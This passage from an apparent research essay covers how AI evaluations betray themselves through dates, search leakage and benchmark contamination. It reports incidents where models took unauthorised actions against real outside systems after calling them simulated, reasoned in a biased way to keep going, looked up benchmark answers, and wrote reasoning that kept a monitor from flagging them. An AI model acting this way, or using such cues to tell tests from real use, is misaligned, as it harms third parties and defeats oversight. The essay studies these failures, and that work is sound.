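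Evaluators should aim to copy what the real product does. If a chat app gives the model the date, the test should do so in the same words and the same place. Many products that companies build on a developer's API include no date. Adding one to a test of such a product might reduce the model's confusion, but the test would then differ from the deployment it represents.

### Supplying recent facts

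A developer can also tell the model about important events since its cutoff, as Anthropic does in its notice for Opus 5. The notice also explains why the model has no memory of these events, which is probably more useful than the news itself because the explanation applies to every event the notice leaves out.

The sentence in the Claude 4.6 prompt about who was president corrected only that fact and would not have helped the model identify a new finance minister. Developers also drop such sentences when newer models no longer need them, so an evaluator who keeps using an old copy of a prompt will end up with one that differs from the real product's.

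Copying the current notice into a test takes almost no effort and makes the test more like deployment when the scenario's date falls between the training cutoff and today. If the scenario is set before the cutoff, the notice would describe events that have not happened yet. The evaluator can use the same notice unchanged for a scenario set after today, because a real notice can also be months old.

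### Training models to expect a gap

A developer could instead train the model to assume that time has passed since its cutoff. This would help in every product, including those with no date in the prompt.

Google DeepMind's results suggest a way to fix date confusion. Deleting examples of it from the training data would probably fail, but replacing them with examples of a model that accepts the date might work, and a few hundred could be enough. The researchers did not try this with Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts, so nobody has shown that it would fix the production model. If it did, later models trained on the fixed model's responses would probably accept the date too.

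This remedy changes the model itself, so it applies equally in tests and real use. It should make the two more alike for scenarios set after the cutoff. A model that accepts unfamiliar news as normal has no reason to treat a true story from September or an invented one from next March as suspect.

Training could have the opposite effect for scenarios set before the cutoff. A model that understands the gap and knows roughly when its training data ends can infer that the present is no earlier than that. Once it stops doubting the date in real sessions, its remaining doubts are better evidence that it is in a test. If it objected to the date in 60% of tests set in the past but only 1% of real sessions, an objection should raise the probability that it is in a test from 10% to about 87%. The Gemini 3 that argued with Karpathy would probably have accepted a scenario set in mid-2024. A better-trained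 model would object, so evaluators who reuse old scenarios will have to move the dates forward.

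## Whether search and live tools expose a test

A model with search can look up facts that its memory lacks, so search should make a fake present easier to spot. How much easier depends on where the search results come from.

### Five levels of access

Suppose an evaluator gives the purchasing agent at the bicycle-light company more and more access to the outside world:

| Access | What the model can verify | What the evaluator has to fake | What can go wrong |
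| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Whether the scenario agrees with itself and with the model's memory | The documents in the prompt | A purchasing agent without tools resembles few real products |
| Simulated tools | Whether the tools' answers agree with each other and with memory | Every search result, web page and reply | The simulator contradicts something it made up earlier |
| Snapshot | Public facts up to the snapshot's date | The clock, the search engine and the effects of the model's actions | Later pages leak in, or pages that should exist are missing |
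| Read-only live services | Most public facts, as of today | The company, its staff and the effects of the model's actions | The company has left no trace on the web, or the test has |
| Full live access | Also whether its actions have real effects | The company and its staff | The model harms real people |

Simulated tools require the evaluator to invent the most. If the model looks up the euro exchange rate, follows a link and then searches for the supplier in Lyon, the simulator has to make up three answers that fit together. But the model can compare these answers only with each other and with its memory, so a wrong rate won't expose the test if it is plausible and consistent. OpenAI's tool simulator falls between two rows of the table because it can consult live services before making up a response.

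If a test gives the model read-only live access and today's date, the company is the test's weak point because the model can look it up in Britain's public register of companies. The evaluator also still has to fake the effects of the model's actions, such as the supplier's reply to an order.

Like checking a certificate, looking something up helps a model detect a test only if the model has reason to believe the query reached the outside world. It can mistake a simulated lookup for a real one, or the reverse.

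### Later pages in an old snapshot

Researchers who test models' forecasting have studied the snapshot problem most closely. They ask a model about an event whose outcome they already know, and try to limit it to information available before the event. The simplest way is to use an ordinary search engine with a date filter.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how well such filters work. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched for pages from before the day each question opened. They fetched about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, and had a language model grade how much each page gave away:

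| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages containing any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The leaks made forecasts look much more accurate. El Lahib and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it. The researchers chose these questions because each had a page that gave the answer, so a typical forecasting study would be less distorted.

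The first row of the table matters most to an evaluator who wants to hide the date, because any event from after the scenario's date shows the model that the date is false. A forecasting study can tolerate later information that is irrelevant to its question, such as a football result. For questions that opened in 2025, 26.6% of the pages from Google contained later information. If pages leaked independently at that rate, a model that read ten of them would see a leak about 95% of the time. Leaks probably cluster by topic, so the true figure should be lower, but still high enough to be a concern. For questions from 2021 and 2022, more than 46% of pages contained later information, because they had more time to change.

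El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets past the filter:

- The owner of an old page updates it. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023.
- A website adds links to new articles. An article from 2016 had a link beside it about a launch in December 2023.
- A page gives the wrong date for itself. One that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
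- A page leaves something out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, so a model could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

Even an unedited page with the right date can hint at later events, because today's search engine selected it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020. One result explained how the Electoral College works, a topic linked to that date mainly because of the 2021 events at the US Capitol.

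A stored snapshot solves the problem of edited pages, since the copies can't change. El Lahib and colleagues recommend snapshots but did not test them. They describe a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch that returns only stored pages but ranks them with live Google search, so the ranking may still reflect what people care about now.

An evaluator can avoid this by building a search engine for the snapshot, but it may look different from a real one. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tests search agents both on the open web, where sources have web addresses, and on a fixed set of documents, where they have document IDs. That setup wasn't meant to hide the difference, but in a safety test, a "web search" that never returned a web address would be an obvious sign of a test.

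Snapshots of code have the same problem. The US standards agency NIST reports that agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs, found information in the repository's history about later changes to the code. An evaluator who restores an old commit therefore also has to delete the later ones.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore anything from after a certain date fails because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge comes from after that date.

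### Missing pages

A snapshot contains only what somebody saved. If the supplier in Lyon has a page but its main competitor doesn't, the model may treat the gap as a sign of a test. This is much weaker evidence than a page from the future, because real websites go offline and search engines miss things, but no real page reports events that haven't happened yet.

Recent news is the exception, because a search for today's headlines on the real web nearly always finds something published that day. If the newest article in the snapshot is three weeks old, the model has good reason to doubt either the date or the tool.

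The evaluator can fix this by giving the scenario the same date as the snapshot, but only for models whose training data doesn't run past that date. Since Anthropic's latest models came out soon after their training cutoffs, a snapshot from October 2026 could be too old for models released early in 2027.

### Models that find their own test

A model with live search may also find the test itself online. Researchers publish benchmarks so that others can repeat their work, and the questions then spread to data-sharing sites, forums and revision websites.

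Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this on six medical benchmarks, mainly with Alibaba's agent Tongyi Deep Research. They found leaks in all six and estimate that these raised scores by up to 4%. By their count, the agent retrieved a page with both the question and its answer for about 24% of questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical exams, but for only about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA.

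How often an agent finds such a page depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. On MedQA, Tongyi retrieved one for fewer than 3% of questions, whereas Google's Gemini Deep Research visited one for 60 of the 100 questions that Wang and colleagues sampled.

Other evaluators have found smaller effects. NIST found in its own logs that models succeeded by cheating, such as by looking up the answer online, in at least 0.3% of runs on the hacking benchmark Cybench and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran those problems, the model still solved 8 of them, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. NIST also cites a larger effect from the testing company Scale AI, which found that blocking Hugging Face, where many benchmarks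 are stored, cut performance by about 15%.

These studies measured scores, and a model can copy an answer without drawing any conclusion about its situation. But a page that names the benchmark is a much clearer sign of a test than a wrong weekday. In Wang and colleagues' data, searches returned a link to a data-hosting, exam or benchmark page for between 30% and 74% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Many of those links are weak evidence of a test, because the count includes general sites such as GitHub. Finding a question on a revision site is also weaker evidence than finding it in a benchmark's files, because real students paste exam questions into chatbots.

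Safety scenarios usually have no answer key, but researchers do publish the scenarios themselves. If the purchasing test appeared in a paper and an evaluator reused it, a model with live search could look up the bicycle-light company and find a description of how the test tries to tempt it. Keeping scenarios private prevents this but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Search that a model doesn't use

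On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said the United States had not invaded Venezuela. The chatbot from Perplexity, a search company, also denied the event and suggested the user had come across misinformation. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

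Wired attributed the errors to training cutoffs, since the data for its version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) instead blames the software that decides when to search. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, this time it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

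Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, got a correct answer within a couple of hours and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem. There was also more news to find by 5 January. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, a product can offer search and still answer from outdated memory.

A model that doesn't search can't catch a mistake that only search would reveal, which limits how often search exposes a test. Evaluators also have to copy how often the real product searches. If the product searches only for some questions but the test makes the model search every time, the model gets more chances to spot a mismatch than it would in deployment. Search also doesn't help a model that dismisses what it finds, as Gemini did when it called its search results simulated.

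### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

The best evidence on how models judge whether their surroundings are real comes from an accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the real systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then looked for similar cases in 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations in six of these runs, which made up three incidents.

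In every case, the evaluator told Claude in the prompt that its environment was a simulation without internet access. But the internet was available, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. This reverses the usual problem, because the environment was real and the evaluator had wrongly called it a simulation.

Six in 141,006 is not the rate at which models misjudge reality, because most of the reviewed runs presumably had no working connection. The cases are more useful for how the three models reasoned:

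- **Claude Opus 4.7** came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. In all four it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, and it carried on anyway. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** considered early in its one run that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Harmful software that it released ran on 15 real systems, and it took the activity that followed for scripted actors.
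- **An internal research model** treated what it found as part of the exercise for most of its one run. It then noticed that a system it had entered had nothing to do with the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

Anthropic's account confirms the two reasons that news reports gave for Mythos 5's mistake. The model didn't recognise the genuine certificate authorities that secured its connections. It also took the year on the machines, 2026, which was correct, as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

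Both reasons seem to come from outdated knowledge. Certificate authorities regularly replace the certificates they sign with, so it is normal for a model to encounter unfamiliar ones. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake about an invented certificate.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models were arguably reasonable to believe they were in a simulation, since the prompt had told them they were. It noted that only the newest of the three models stopped after recognising a real target, but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

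### Anthropic's second look

By 10 September, Anthropic had published a longer assessment that partly withdrew this account. Its first search had missed some transcripts, and a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated, but it assumed that other people's machines were part of the exercise. It had first tried to give up on the task, but another configuration error prevented it.

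Anthropic also regretted its claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them on the models' own statements. It now describes two faults: biased reasoning (interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even though this could cause harm).

To measure the bias, Anthropic showed each tool response from the Mythos 5 run, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly described only about 1% that way, attributed 72% to the simulation, and didn't address the question for the other 27%. For responses from the period when the internal model was deliberating about whether the internet was real, the fresh copies judged 66% to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% for the original.

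These gaps probably overstate the bias. The fresh copies had not seen the prompt that ruled out internet access, so they had less reason to expect a simulation, and the researchers had asked them directly. Still, a model that reasoned well would have revised its conclusion as the evidence built up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after reading the prompt a model assigns a 1% probability to its connection being real, and that each independent sign of the real internet is 19 times as likely on a real connection as on a simulated one. One sign should raise the probability to about 16%, two to 78% and three to almost 99%. A model that weighs each sign against its starting probability, ignoring earlier signs, never gets past 16%.

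Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as its run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether they might. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers said they might. That share fell to around 15% by about a tenth of the way through the run, and later to nearly zero for a long stretch.

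The internal model did investigate and found a genuine security certificate, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. Evidently, both can happen on the real internet too. The model decided that it was in a sealed copy of the entire internet, which it at one point imagined was "future-dated". That theory can explain any evidence, but an evaluator is unlikely to copy the whole internet for one exercise.

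### Evidence that changed words more than actions

Anthropic also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The model then mentioned that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one continuation, it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

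A plain statement worked better. When a tool response included a statement that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with its original approach, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The internal model may have stopped by luck. When the researchers reran it from the point where it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when they made the company look fictional, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real.

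Permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. The model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unedited continuations and about 67% of those with a domain record showing an established business. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.

In these continuations another Claude model usually made up the tool responses, so the researchers were studying mistakes about reality inside a partial simulation. The comparisons between versions are more trustworthy than the percentages. They suggest that recognising a real system and treating it carefully are separate abilities, and that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 were worse at treating it carefully. A test can therefore convince a model that it is real and still not show how the model would behave if told plainly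 that the stakes were real.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an automated monitor. When Anthropic later ran the monitor on the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic did not find a single cause. It suggests that its models may lean towards thinking they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website was fake. It was right about the website, and training gave it few chances to learn the consequences of being wrong.

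### Live access and real people

With full live access, an evaluator no longer has to simulate news, prices, certificates or strangers, but the model can then harm real people. UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models that could reach the live internet. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised actions that targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, including those against the software maintainer mentioned earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

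Access to the real internet didn't make the agents behave as though it were real, either. Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports no known real-world harm but says it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

Read-only access avoids most of this danger, and for a task like purchasing it has few drawbacks. The model can check the exchange rate and the supplier, while the evaluator intercepts its emails and orders and fakes the replies. Hacking exercises are harder to run this way because the model has to change things on other machines to do the task.

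Telling the model that everything is simulated protects nobody if the statement is false, and it gives the model a reason to dismiss accurate evidence to the contrary. Even when the statement is true, it weakens the test, which then measures how the model behaves on the assumption that nobody can be harmed.

Evaluators could instead tell the model which systems it may touch. This instruction remains correct even if someone has left a connection open, and the model doesn't have to judge what is real to follow it. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of this kind would probably have prevented the incidents. Opus 4.7's response to the notices supports that, but the effect can wear off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder about the permitted systems was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after reading it. A test that states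 the limits also no longer shows whether the model would have worked them out for itself.

Letting the model give up also seems to help. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of losing its original target.

Evaluators still can't directly test how well a model judges whether its situation is real. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation and ran it 150 times per model. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, and may have been able to tell because a language model had written the messages from the supposed humans. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model recognised the simulation or would call anything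 a simulation when it wanted to finish its task. Finding out would require a test on the real internet, where a model that failed would harm somebody.
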